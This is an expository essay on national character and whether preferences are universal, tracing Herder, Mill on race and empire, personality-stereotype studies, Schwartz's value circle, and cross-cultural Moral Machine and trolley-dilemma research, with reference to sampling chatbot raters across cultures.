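The German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder objected to ranking peoples at all. In *This Too a Philosophy of History for the Formation of Humanity* (1774), he argued that every nation has the centre of its happiness within itself. Anyone who judges the Egyptians by Greek standards, or medieval Europe by eighteenth-century ones, will find them childish or barbarous only because they wanted different things.

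Herder's view may mean that different things make different peoples happy, or that no outsider can fairly judge a people's way of life. A survey could partly confirm or refute the first claim but could not settle the second. His view also works best for a people whose members agree, since a dissenting minority has its own standard of happiness.

### Mill's changing view of race

In the 1840s, Mill accepted more of the racial thinking of his time than he did later. Reviewing Jules Michelet's history of France in 1844, he wrote that no reasonable inquirer could now doubt the great influence of race on national character. He thought the French and the Irish were both excitable, sociable, vain and careless about the truth. Since their histories had been so different, he asked what besides their "Gaelic blood" could explain the likeness.

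Mill's reasoning here was poor by the standards of his own *Logic*. The French and the Irish also shared a Catholic upbringing, and most of them lived on the land. The likeness itself was only an impression. In the same review, Mill was more careful about the Germanic tribes, whose loyalty to their leaders Michelet attributed to race. Mill replied that these tribes had conquered a large territory with few men and could not let their bonds relax, and that the Gauls would have behaved the same way in their place.

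By the end of the decade Mill was attacking racial explanations outright. In his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) he wrote that attributing differences of conduct and character to "inherent natural differences" was the most vulgar way of ignoring social influences. His main example was the supposed laziness of the Irish. Under the cottier system, peasants rented small plots on terms that left them no better off for working harder, and Mill thought any race would be idle under those terms. He pointed out that nobody worked harder than Irish labourers in England and America. This comparison is better evidence than anything in the Michelet review because it looks at one people in different circumstances. The more energetic Irish may have been likelier to emigrate, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it does refute the claim that the Irish as a people are innately idle.

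In 1849 the essayist Thomas Carlyle wrote that Black people were born to serve whites. Mill answered in 1850 that no people was entitled to treat its own civilisation as proof that it was born superior. Societies have very rarely improved without help from others, he argued, so a particular people's failure to do so is no evidence about its capacity. He added that, to judge by their sculptures, the ancient Egyptians had been Black, and that the Greeks had learned their first lessons in civilisation from them. Varouxakis suggests that this could serve as a direct reply to Hume's footnote. Mill's point about how rarely societies improve unaided is the stronger one, since it doesn't depend on the Egyptians' race.

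Mill never gave up the idea of inborn temperament. In his defense of the Irish, he called them a pleasure-loving and "sensitively organized" people. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), he wrote that the Romans probably had the same excitable nature as the Greeks, but stern discipline had turned it into an opposite national character. On this view, people may inherit a disposition, but their institutions determine how it develops. He told one correspondent that education, legislation and social circumstances had far more effect than race and climate combined.

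*John Stuart Mill on Race* (1998), a later article by Varouxakis, concludes that Mill indulged in talk of race and climate only to a minor extent. This is fair to his later writings, but the remark about Gaelic blood is more than a slip. The likely reason for the change, given in Varouxakis's thesis, is that Mill increasingly saw what others were using racial theories to defend, including slavery. James Hunt, who founded the Anthropological Society of London and favoured slavery, wrote an article against Mill in 1866. Mill's motive was honourable, and he was right that his opponents had not shown any difference to be inborn, but he had no new measurements and could not say how much temperaments varied.

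### National character as a reason for despotism

Mill believed that character could change, but he did not oppose empire. In *On Liberty* (1859) he wrote that despotism is a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided that it aims to improve them and actually does so. He had spent most of his adult life working for the East India Company, which governed much of India.

The justification uses national character in two ways that Varouxakis distinguishes in Mill's writings. Mill treated a people's existing character as a fact that legislators must take into account, and a better character as the goal of their laws. In India, the existing character supposedly made the people unready to govern themselves, and the hope of improving it gave the British a reason to stay. Mill could argue that British rule would prepare Indians for freedom only because he thought character was malleable rather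 than fixed at birth.

His father, James Mill, had supplied much of the background. *The Driving Force of Progress* (Buono, 2025) describes how James Mill's *History of British India* portrayed Indians as untruthful, passive and idle. Mill blamed most of these faults on bad government. He argued that subjects of an absolute ruler lie to protect themselves, and that people do not work hard when a ruler can take what they produce. He concluded that British rule should change Indian society from outside.

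If despotism makes people passive and deceitful, however, a second despotism is unlikely to cure them. British officials might have protected property better than earlier rulers did, but they still denied Indians the practice of governing themselves. Mill had made this kind of point to Comte when he explained that household slaves learned only to obey. He could reply that people must learn to obey laws before they can make them, but the rulers would decide when Indians were ready to govern themselves, and they had an interest in putting off that decision indefinitely.

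Mill's evidence was as weak as his argument. In *A Turn to Empire* (2005), the political theorist Jennifer Pitts criticises him for sorting societies crudely into civilised and barbarous. India had judges, merchants and village councils as well as people with no experience of public business. Even if a fair count had shown that most Indians lacked some relevant skill, excluding all Indians would have treated an average as a fact about each person. Herder's objection also applies, because the British decided both what counted as improvement and how to achieve it.

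### From portraits to samples

National character became a research subject for governments during the Second World War, when the United States wanted to know how its enemies and allies would behave. Many of the researchers belonged to the culture and personality movement, which combined anthropology with ideas from psychoanalysis. The anthropologist Ruth Benedict studied Japan for the Office of War Information. Since she could not go there, she interviewed Japanese immigrants in the United States and studied Japanese books and films. Her account became *The Chrysanthemum and the Sword* (1946). Soon after the war, the English writer Geoffrey Gorer tried to explain parts of the Russian character by the custom of swaddling infants tightly.

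Gorer's reasoning resembles Mill's plan for ethology, with Freud's theory of childhood replacing the laws of association. Like Mill's plan, it is weak because it can explain opposite outcomes. A swaddled child might grow up rebellious because it hated restraint or submissive because it was used to it. Benedict's method was better suited to describing norms, such as what the Japanese thought they owed their parents, because a few well-informed people can explain a rule that everyone knows. It could not show how many people felt bound by the rule or how many followed it.

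In a 1954 handbook chapter, *National Character: The Study of Modal Personality and Sociocultural Systems*, the American sociologist Alex Inkeles and psychologist Daniel Levinson defined national character as the relatively enduring personality traits that are modal, or most common, among a society's adults. Under this definition, researchers have to examine many individuals from a representative sample instead of inferring a typical person from novels, laws or child-rearing customs. A society may have several modes, in which case no single description will fit it.

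A national average can hide divisions within a country. Suppose 100 people in each of two countries answer a question about deference to authority on a scale from 1 to 10. In the first country, 45 people score 2 and 55 score 8. In the second, 70 score 5 and 30 score 6. Both averages are 5.3, so by that measure the countries have the same character, but the first contains two opposed groups and nobody in it scores near the average.

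Inkeles and Levinson thus required researchers to count how common a trait was. Their word "enduring" refers to traits that persist in a person, and a single survey cannot show whether those traits are inborn or will be common in the next generation. In 1954, hardly any study of national character had a sample good enough to establish even how common a trait was.

### Testing stereotypes against personality scores

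Half a century later, Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005) had data from enough countries to test popular beliefs on a large scale. For *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, they collected ratings of national character from 3,989 people and compared them with the average personality scores of members of the same cultures. Some of the scores came from people describing themselves and others from observers describing someone else. The observer scores matter because people may flatter themselves but have less reason to flatter an acquaintance.

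Raters gave a consistent picture of their culture's typical member, but that picture did not match the measured averages. Agreement among raters is therefore weak evidence that a stereotype is true. If a thousand people learned from the same jokes and schoolbooks that their nation is disorderly, they will agree that it is, whether or not it is true. Mongabay's *Simplified stereotypes of typical Americans, Brazilians, Chinese are common but mistaken* (2005) reports the researchers' view that such beliefs are social constructions, probably based on a culture's economic conditions, history, customs, myths and values.

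That conclusion assumes that the personality scores are right. When two measures disagree, at least one is wrong about the differences between countries, but the disagreement does not show which. In *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* (2008), Steven Heine, Emma Buchtel and Ara Norenzayan looked for a third kind of evidence. They concentrated on conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful, punctual and hard-working. They measured it with national figures that do not depend on anyone's description of a personality, including how fast people walked in cities, how quickly postal clerks worked and how accurate public clocks were.

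These figures correlated closely with beliefs about national character, but not with people's descriptions of themselves or their acquaintances. On this evidence, the stereotypes that Terracciano and colleagues had judged unfounded were a better guide than those descriptions to which countries were conscientious. Heine and colleagues argued that the personality scores were misleading because people judge themselves and their friends against others around them. A fairly punctual person in a very punctual country may honestly report being careless.

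The result is stronger evidence against self-reports than for stereotypes. It concerns only one trait, which is unusually easy to observe. Anybody can see whether trains run late, but it is harder to see whether a nation is anxious or imaginative. Stereotypes could also match the measurements because both depend on wealth, even if people do not judge character accurately. Rich countries can afford good clocks and well-equipped post offices, and people may assume that a rich nation must be hard-working. This explanation would fit the suggestion by Terracciano and colleagues that stereotypes draw on economic conditions. Comparing countries of similar wealth would be a fairer test.

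Even an accurate stereotype about conscientiousness would be a belief about an average. It would not show that most people in a country are punctual, or that their grandchildren will be. Behavior may also change with circumstances, so a clerk who serves customers quickly in one post office might slow down in another with longer queues and worse pay.

Preference data help here because they record choices as well as self-descriptions. If researchers asked raters in the two populations from the grief example how religious they were, both groups might rate themselves 6 out of 10 on average, because people compare themselves with their neighbours. One group might still choose the spiritual reply 80 times in 100 and the other 30.

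## What it would mean for a preference to be universal

Choices of 80 and 30 refute the claim that every rater prefers the spiritual reply, but people who call a preference universal often mean something weaker, perhaps only that some people in every society have it. Liking music is universal only in this weaker sense. Singh (2025), in *Cultural Universals*, lists music with language, ownership and the use of fire as traits of every known human population, yet a small minority of people with normal hearing get no pleasure from music. A trait found in every society also doesn't have to come from a shared liking. Singh notes that environments impose some of the same constraints on everyone, and people who need to cook and keep warm will use fire whether or not they are born liking it.

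Others call a preference universal if everyone has the psychological mechanism behind it, even if some people have never had the preference itself. A woman whose partners have all been faithful may never have felt jealous, but she may still have the mechanism that makes other people jealous.

When survey researchers call a preference universal, they usually mean that people in every society rank one thing above another on average. But something can rank first on average even if nobody puts it first. Suppose that half the people in a country rate tradition 7, kindness 5 and pleasure 1, while the other half rate pleasure 7, kindness 5 and tradition 1. Kindness has the highest average, at 5 against 4 for each of the others, but it is nobody's first choice. If every country were like this, the preference for kindness would be universal only as an average.

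Whether a preference is universal also depends on how one describes it. Perhaps nearly all bereaved people want comfort, but fewer want it from a stranger, and the spiritual reply makes sense only to someone who has a faith. Vague descriptions make universal claims easier to defend, but a chatbot has to give a specific reply.

### Grades of universality

In *Psychological Universals* (2005), the psychologists Ara Norenzayan and Steven Heine proposed a way to grade claims of universality. They treat mental processes as tools and ask whether people in all cultures have a given tool, whether they use it for the same purpose, and whether they are equally likely to use it in the same situation.

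| Grade | What cultures have in common | What it would mean for religious comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility universal | The process, its purpose and how readily people use it | Bereaved people everywhere turn to religion for consolation, and equally readily |
| Functional universal | The process and its purpose | They turn to it for consolation everywhere, but more readily in some places |
| Existential universal | The process only | People everywhere can turn to it, but for consolation in one place and to show respect for the dead in another |
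| Nonuniversal | Nothing, because some cultures lack the process | In some places nobody has learned to look to religion for comfort |

Their example of a nonuniversal is abacus reasoning, since only people who have trained on an abacus can calculate by picturing the beads.

If raters in the two populations faced the same situation, the 80 and 30 figures count against the top grade but do not help to choose between the next two. The 30 raters in the less devout population may find religious words consoling, as most raters in the other population do, or they may just think it polite to speak that way to a stranger who might be religious. Developers would need to know the raters' reasons, and the written explanations in Community Alignment could help them find out.

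A count of zero would not establish the bottom grade either, because people who ignore religion when rating chatbot replies may turn to it when a child dies. But a few clear cases in each society are enough to show that a process exists everywhere, so existential claims are much easier to defend than accessibility claims. A developer who wants raters in Ohio to stand in for users in Uttar Pradesh, however, needs something close to an accessibility universal. Knowing that people in both places *can* find prayer consoling is little help in predicting which reply most of them would choose.

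### One evolved psychology, many behaviours

The best-known argument that everyone has the same psychological mechanisms is in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* by Tooby and Cosmides (1990), two American founders of evolutionary psychology. They distinguish innate psychology, the mechanisms that human genes specify, from manifest psychology, the traits and behaviour that an observer sees. They think innate psychology is nearly the same in everyone and produces different manifest psychologies in different conditions.

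Their case rests on sexual reproduction. A complex mechanism, whether an eye or a system for detecting cheats, needs many genes that work together, but each parent passes on a random half of their genes. Suppose for simplicity that a mechanism needs 50 genes, that a person either has or lacks each one, and that people inherit each one independently of the others. If half the population has each gene, the chance of having all 50 is ½⁵⁰, or less than one in a quadrillion. Even if 99% of people have each gene, about 40% will lack at least one. The mechanism can work reliably only if almost everybody has all the genes for it, so natural selection tends to make them universal.

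People still differ genetically in thousands of ways, and Tooby and Cosmides explain much of this by disease. Germs that have adapted to one person's proteins do less well in a neighbour with different ones, so selection favours biochemical variety. Tooby and Cosmides compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. The houses are the same to live in, but termites can eat only the wooden one. As a side effect, differences in proteins may also make one person quicker to anger than another, though both have the same basic machinery for anger.

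The argument allows for an inherited difference in design only if a single gene can switch it on. For example, men and women share almost all their genes, and a gene on the Y chromosome determines which of two developmental programmes runs. Tooby and Cosmides therefore call a design universal if people of the same sex and age share it.

If Tooby and Cosmides are right, the Swiss cannot have inherited a different kind of mind from the Irish, which counts against the idea of inborn national character. They also cite estimates that 85% of human genetic variation lies within local groups, 8% between tribes or nations of the same "race" and only 7% between "races". But they allow for small inherited differences of degree between populations, for example in the average threshold for anger.

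Jealousy is their main example of how one mechanism can produce different people. They suppose that everyone has an evolved mechanism that monitors for signs of infidelity, with slightly different male and female versions. A wife who knows that her husband is having an affair may be jealous for as long as it lasts, and a man who is less attractive than his wife may become jealous on weaker evidence than other men would. A personality test would record lasting differences between these people and their neighbours, although the underlying mechanism is the same.

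### Association and adaptation

This reasoning has the same form as Mill's, in which universal laws of mind produce different characters in different circumstances. But Mill relied on association, a general process that can link almost any two experiences. Tooby and Cosmides think that a mind with only general-purpose processes could not have solved the problems our ancestors faced, such as choosing mates, avoiding poisons and dealing with threats, so they expect the mind to have many specialised mechanisms. They also think that evolution has settled which features of the surroundings can affect development, and how. For example, diet determines whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen, but music has no effect on her growth.

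The two theories can lead to different predictions about the grief replies. On Mill's theory, people who heard prayers in every childhood sorrow should find religious words soothing even when they come from a machine. Suppose instead that people have an evolved mechanism for judging whether someone who offers sympathy will stand by them. (Tooby and Cosmides do not propose this mechanism.) Religious words might then be comforting because they show that the speaker belongs to the same community, and they should lose much of their effect when a chatbot produces them. Researchers could test this by telling some raters that a neighbour wrote the replies and others that a machine did.

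The argument from genes is strong, but it applies only to complex adaptations, and it does not show that any particular preference comes from one. A fondness for hymns might come from a specialised mechanism for group loyalty or from ordinary learning. If it comes from learning, the argument has no bearing on how many people share it.

The claim that the mind must consist mostly of specialised mechanisms needs separate support. Tooby and Cosmides drew some of that support from artificial intelligence, where researchers had found that even moving a few blocks around required elaborate built-in procedures. This evidence is much weaker now that language models learn many different tasks through one general training procedure. But these models train on far more text than any child hears, and evolution may have specialised the human mind even if it did not have to.

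Defenders of Mill's theory can always blame an unexpected result on some unrecorded circumstance, and the same objection applies to Tooby and Cosmides's theory. They have a partial answer, which is to require evidence of design. The parts of a trait must fit together, and people's responses must fit their conditions, in a way that would have helped ancestors to reproduce. But an inventive researcher can think of a reproductive benefit for most behaviour after observing it, so the requirement is a serious test only when researchers state the expected pattern in advance.

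### Whether the species has a nature

The philosopher of biology David Hull thought that the theory of evolution ruled out human nature. As Machery explains in *A Plea for Human Nature* (2008), Hull's article "On Human Nature" (1986) argues against the idea that humans have an essence, a set of properties that all humans share and that make them human. Biologists do not define a species this way. A dog with three legs and no bark is still a dog, because it descends from dogs. Members of a species vary, and Hull said that traits which all of them have and no other species has are "temporary, contingent and relatively rare". He also rejected a looser version, in which an animal is human if it has enough traits from a list, because there are indefinitely many ways to sort organisms by shared traits.

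Machery accepts all this and proposes defining human nature instead as the set of properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. He compares describing it to writing a field guide to birds. Walking on two legs and fearing sudden noises both belong to human nature, although some people cannot walk, brain injuries can remove the fear, and many other animals startle too. These properties don't have to be permanent, and there is nothing wrong with people who lack them.

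Machery's definition of human nature depends on what causes a trait as well as how many people have it. The belief that water is wet does not count, because people learn it by touching water. Similarly, if 95% of raters in every literate population preferred replies without spelling mistakes, the obvious explanation would be schooling. Under this definition, agreement among raters is never enough to show that a preference belongs to human nature.

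Critics can object that evolution contributes to everything people believe, since nobody could learn that water is wet without an evolved sense of touch. Machery replies that a trait must have its own evolutionary history. Human shame probably does, as a modified form of an emotion in the common ancestors of humans and great apes, but the belief that water is wet isn't a modified form of an earlier trait. This test will be harder to apply to the wish for company in grief, which might be an old primate response, a custom, or a custom that grew up around the response.

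Machery also leaves out traits that differ between the sexes, because he wants "human nature" to refer to what people have in common. Tooby and Cosmides consider a mechanism with a male and a female version as much a part of human nature as any other. Ramsey, in *Human Nature*, thinks it is a mistake to sort traits into those that belong to our nature and those that don't, and looks instead at how traits cluster. On this kind of account, a general tendency for people who grew up with prayer to find it consoling could be part of human nature, even though many people never pray. Such a tendency is close to what Mill meant by a law of the formation of character.

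None of these definitions supports the universalist's assumption that any competent group of raters will do. Hull denies that biology supplies a universal human nature, and the others define human nature in terms of mechanisms, causes or patterns that are compatible with very different choices.

### Schwartz's circle of values

The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz looked for patterns of this kind in what people say they value. He proposed ten basic values and arranged them in a circle, so that neighbours go together and opposites conflict:

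- Self-direction and stimulation (independent thought, novelty) lie opposite security, conformity and tradition.
- Universalism and benevolence (concern for everyone, and for the people close to you) lie opposite power and achievement.
- Hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure, sits between stimulation and achievement.

*Universals in the Content and Structure of Values* (1992) tested Schwartz's circular arrangement of values in 20 countries. People rated more than 50 items, such as wealth, obedience and an exciting life, as guiding principles in their own lives, on a scale from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Within each sample, Schwartz calculated how strongly the ratings of each pair of items were correlated. A computer then plotted the items on a map, placing those with similar patterns of ratings close together. The theory predicted that the items for each value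 would fall in one region and that the regions would follow one another in the expected order. If people who prized wealth had also tended to prize equality and forgiveness, the items would not have formed the predicted circle.

The main oppositions appeared in nearly all samples, though neighbouring values such as tradition and conformity often overlapped. Schwartz drew the boundaries between regions after seeing the map, which gave him some leeway, but no choice of boundaries could have put power next to universalism. He also considered adding spirituality as a value but found no set of items that represented it consistently across cultures. Its absence is a problem for anyone trying to choose between the grief replies.

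Because rating abstract nouns is an unusual task and the circle had not appeared clearly everywhere, Schwartz, Melech and colleagues tried another method in *Extending the Cross-Cultural Validity of the Theory of Basic Human Values*. They gave respondents short descriptions of people and asked how similar each person was to them. They found much the same structure in representative samples of 3,210 South Africans and 5,867 Italians, and among 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14. *Cross-Cultural Evidence for the Theory of Basic Values*, a help page from Resonate, a company that sells consumer data, reports the main oppositions in representative samples from 37 countries. It is less certain that the ten values cover everything people care about. In a proposal for measuring them, the European Social Survey (2023) calls the list only "probably comprehensive" of the major orientations that people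 recognise across cultures.

The circle shows that people who care more than their neighbours about tradition tend to care less about novelty. This can be true both in a country where nearly everyone is traditional and in one where hardly anyone is, so the circle does not show that people want the same things.

### A shared ranking with different priorities

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, asked whether societies also agree about which values matter most. They compared average ratings from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, schoolteachers in 56 nations and college students in 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism generally ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. In 83% of the samples, the ranking correlated at least 0.80 with the overall one, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

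That is an impressive amount of agreement, but a correlation of 0.80 still allows differences that matter. Suppose tradition ranks ninth of the ten values in the overall list, and one country ranks it fourth but keeps the other nine in the same order. The rank correlation between the two lists is still 0.82, so this country would belong to the 83%, as would a country with the standard ranking. But Schwartz counts religious devotion as part of tradition, so the first country might well prefer the spiritual reply while the second preferred the secular one.

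People in two countries can rank values in the same order but differ in how far apart they rate them, and the size of that gap affects what they do when two values conflict. If people in one country rate benevolence 6 and tradition 5.5 on average, many of them will be torn when a friend asks for help on a holy day. In a country where the averages are 6 and 2, most people will simply go and help.

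Schwartz and Bardi therefore recommend comparing each group's ranking with the common one, using Singapore and the United States as examples. A country that ranks tradition seventh is unusually traditional if most countries rank it ninth, even though seventh place may look like indifference. Conversely, a high rating for benevolence doesn't set a people apart when almost every people rates it highly.

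Schwartz and Bardi explain the common ranking by what societies need to function. Every group depends on cooperation among people who live and work together, so parents and teachers everywhere have reason to encourage benevolence and discourage the pursuit of power. In Mill's terms, the shared ranking is an empirical law, and their explanation attributes it to circumstances shared by all the societies studied. An inborn preference for kindness would predict the same ranking, and so would a universal habit of describing oneself to researchers as kind.

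Much of the evidence comes from teachers and students. Schwartz had good reason to compare teachers with teachers, because a difference between two countries is then less likely to be due to occupation or education. But matching also makes agreement between countries weaker evidence that a preference is universal, because teachers everywhere have spent many years in school, work in similar institutions and are paid partly to pass on approved values. Students are mostly young, and in many countries they are better off and more familiar with foreign ideas than other people their age. They might agree with students abroad more than with farmers in their own country.

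The 13 broader national samples partly address this worry, since they produced a similar ranking. Thirteen nations is still a small number, though, and national surveys reach few people who have never been to school or who live by herding or hunting. The South African, Italian and Ugandan samples included a wider range of people, but Schwartz and colleagues used them to test the circular arrangement of values, so they do not show whether a Ugandan herder ranks benevolence above tradition.

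## Moral dilemmas and bargaining games across societies

Moral dilemmas and bargaining games make people choose between things they value, whereas in a survey they can rate kindness and tradition equally highly without saying what they would give up for either. Researchers have run both in dozens of countries and in a few farming and hunting communities that national surveys rarely reach.

Populations can differ in how strongly they prefer a reply or in which reply they prefer. If 80 of 100 raters in one population and 60 of 100 in another choose the spiritual reply to the grief message, both populations prefer it, but the first does so more strongly. If the figures are 80 and 30, the preference reverses, and a developer who sampled only the first population would be wrong about most people in the second. A universalist can accept many differences in strength but not many reversals.

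### The Moral Machine

In 2016 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched a website called the Moral Machine. It showed visitors a driverless car whose brakes had failed. Somebody would die whether the car stayed on course or swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

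Each dilemma set one group of up to five characters against another. The 20 possible characters included babies, doctors, criminals, homeless people and pets. Each session had 13 dilemmas: two for each of six attributes (species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status) and one that was entirely random. In every dilemma, the program also randomly varied three other attributes: whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether that group was inside the car or on the road, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

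For each attribute, the researchers estimated how much it changed a group's chance of survival, averaged over everything else in the scene. The effect of age, for example, is

P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if old)

and it came to 0.49. When a young group faces an old one, the two probabilities add up to 1, so visitors spared the young about 75 times in 100 and the old about 25 times. Chance decided which other features went with youth, and over millions of decisions those features balance out. The 0.49 therefore measures the influence of age itself on visitors' choices. But chance did not decide which country each visitor grew up in, so the experiment can show that age matters more to visitors from one country than from another without showing why.

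Worldwide, the three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also favoured women over men and people of high status over people of low status. They slightly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers and letting the car stay on course.

About 490,000 visitors also answered questions about their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. Awad and colleagues split them into two groups by each characteristic and found that both groups always leaned the same way. For instance, men and women both tended to spare women, but women did so more often.

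### Volunteers and forced choices

These visitors were self-selected. They came because the site had spread online, and Awad and colleagues describe them as probably close to the internet-connected, technically minded people who might buy a driverless car early. Forty million decisions make the random error tiny but do not reduce this selection bias. The bias may well exaggerate the agreement between countries, as it may have done among the students whom Schwartz and Bardi compared. It may also distort the differences, because internet users are less typical of their compatriots in a poor country than in a rich one.

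The site also made visitors choose between two groups, with no option to treat them equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this made people appear to want lives treated unequally. When they gave people the option of having the car ignore characteristics such as age and sex, most chose it.

Suppose that 80 visitors in 100 think age should not matter and click at random, while the other 20 always spare the young. The young would survive 60 times in 100, which would look like a general preference for youth even though most visitors had none. But with an effect as large as 0.49, at most 51 visitors in 100 could have clicked at random, and only if all the others spared the young every time. Most of those who wanted equal treatment must therefore have favoured the young when they had to choose. That is a real preference, but it is different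 from thinking that cars should favour children.

Visitors had one way to ignore the characters, which was to let the car go straight every time. If half of them had done so while the others paid no attention to the car's direction, the effect of staying on course would have been about 0.5. The actual effect was one of the weakest of the nine, so few visitors can have followed this rule consistently. Perhaps it did not occur to them, or they disliked leaving the matter to chance. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) points out that what people choose does not by itself establish what is right, so whether a car should act on any of these preferences is a separate question.

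### Three clusters of countries

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 with at least 100 respondents, described each by its nine effects, and had a computer repeatedly merge the most similar ones. Three large clusters emerged:

- a Western cluster of North America and much of Europe
- an Eastern cluster that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia
- a Southern cluster of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence

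The preferences for the young and for people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger preference for women. Language does not explain the grouping well. Spain was grouped with Portugal and other European countries instead of Spanish-speaking America, and the same clusters appeared among visitors who looked at the pictures without opening the written descriptions.

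Before grouping the countries, the researchers converted each effect into a score for how far a country was above or below the average country, so the comparison does not show that the Eastern cluster prefers to spare the old. If the age effect averages 0.49 across countries with a standard deviation of 0.10, a country with an effect of 0.34 scores −1.5, even though its visitors spare the young 67 times in 100. The conversion also gives all nine attributes equal weight, so a trivial difference over swerving counts as much as a large one over age. This kind of procedure will sort any set of countries into clusters, even countries that differ very little, so the clusters' resemblance to familiar cultural regions is a better reason to take them seriously than the fact that the procedure produced them.

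Awad and colleagues then compared the preferences with other facts about the countries. In more individualistic countries, visitors cared more about saving the larger group and the young. In richer countries with stronger legal institutions, they were harder on pedestrians who crossed illegally. People in countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. Visitors almost everywhere favoured women, and more so where women's health and survival compared well with men's.

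The researchers do not claim to have found causes. They offer two possible explanations for the correlation with inequality. People who see rich and poor treated unequally every day may come to think this is right, or egalitarian norms may reduce both the inequality and the favouritism. If the first explanation is correct, a tax reform that narrowed the gap between rich and poor should eventually change people's answers about crashes. If the second is correct, it would not necessarily do so. Mill's distinction between empirical and causal laws applies here, because a developer who has only the correlation cannot tell which prediction to trust.

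### Three trolley cases in 42 countries

The same website offered an older set of dilemmas, in which a runaway railway wagon is about to kill five people:

- In **Switch**, a man can divert the wagon to a side track, where it will kill one person.
- In **Loop**, the side track leads back to the five, and they survive only because the one person's body stops the wagon.
- In **Footbridge**, the man can save the five only by pushing a large person off a bridge into the wagon's path.

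All three cases trade one life for five. In Loop, unlike in Switch, the victim's death is arguably the means of saving the others rather than a side effect. Footbridge adds physical force.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, reported answers from 70,000 people, with at least 200 from each country. On average across countries, 81% would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. Support for the sacrifice followed this order in all 42 countries. Earlier studies had often been too small to detect the difference between Switch and Loop. Here, that difference was about the same size in every country with a large sample, while the difference between Loop and Footbridge varied.

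This is among the best evidence for a shared direction in moral judgment, but it concerns how people compare the cases, and people in the 42 countries may still answer each case differently. The average for Footbridge was 51% and countries varied a good deal around it, so the majority almost certainly favored pushing in some countries and opposed it in others. An assistant advising the man on the bridge could not work out whether he should push from the fact that people everywhere find Switch more acceptable.

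The order of the averages also doesn't show how each person thinks. Averages of 81% for Switch and 72% for Loop could arise if only 9 people in 100 answered the two cases differently and the other 91 thought them equivalent.

The people who answered were also alike in other ways. Of the 20,000 or so who completed a survey about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32, 73% had a college education, and most were secular. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this, but still think it appropriate to attribute the common order to basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they give no evidence for this. The objection is fair, because nearly every legal system distinguishes between killing someone directly and letting harm happen as a side effect, and people could learn the distinction from laws, parents or films.

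To explain why acceptance varied, the researchers looked at relational mobility, meaning how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Earlier experiments had found that people who would sacrifice one to save five seem less trustworthy. Where friends are hard to replace, people have a lot to lose by seeming untrustworthy, so they may avoid opinions that favor the sacrifice or come to find them unthinkable. Across the 23 countries with data, acceptance rose with relational mobility, with correlations of 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge.

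The result could have gone the other way, which counts in favour of this explanation. Where people change friends often, they might compete harder to look trustworthy and so reject the sacrifice more. But the pattern came mostly from a handful of Asian countries, while the rest were bunched together with high mobility and high acceptance. The experiments on trustworthiness also covered only Western societies. If people in Japan or India do not distrust someone who would divert the wagon, the explanation fails even though the correlation remains.

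### Further tests, and two villages

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, tested two of the proposed causes separately. They had 27,502 people in 45 countries rate the sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). Different people read different versions, so the researchers could compare ratings when the man used his own strength against the victim with ratings when he did not.

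Personal force lowered ratings by 0.85 points in the Eastern countries, 1.10 in the Southern and 0.59 in the Western. Psychologists first found this effect in the West, but it was no weaker elsewhere. It also appeared when the researchers replaced the trolley with a speedboat. This is stronger evidence of a shared direction across societies than the 42-country study provides, because the comparison isolates one feature and the researchers published their plan in advance.

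In their second test, the researchers examined whether force matters more when the victim's death is the means of saving the others. It clearly did in the Western countries. The Eastern results were inconclusive, and the Southern ones depended on the dilemma and on which participants were included. This is weak evidence of a cultural difference, because the team excluded 81% of its participants from the main analysis, most often because they already knew such dilemmas. The team had wanted 1,800 people in each region for this test but had only 323 in the East and 690 in the South. People in the East were also twice as likely as those in the West to find the dilemmas confusing. The researchers had expected both force and intention to matter more in collectivistic countries but found no strong evidence of this.

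All these participants had internet access. In *Small-scale utilitarianism*, Winking and Koster (2021) read the dilemmas aloud, with pictures, in a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito farmers in Nicaragua. They also wrote a local version in which stampeding cattle replace the trolley and a man can either close a gate or push someone into the gap in a fence. In this version, 94% of villagers said they would close the gate and 62% said they would push the person. With the trolley, the figures were 94% and 78%. Acceptance was higher than in almost all of the 42 countries. As in those countries, fewer people would push someone than take the other action, although the difference in the trolley version was small enough to be due to chance.

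When 120 villagers instead rated someone else's decision from "very bad" to "very good", the order nearly disappeared, with average ratings out of 5 of 3.70 for pulling the switch and 3.64 for pushing the man. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized difference, so if the villagers do object to pushing, they object less than most people elsewhere. Some of their comments were about practical matters, such as one villager's remark about five deaths that "It's a lot of work to bury all of them."

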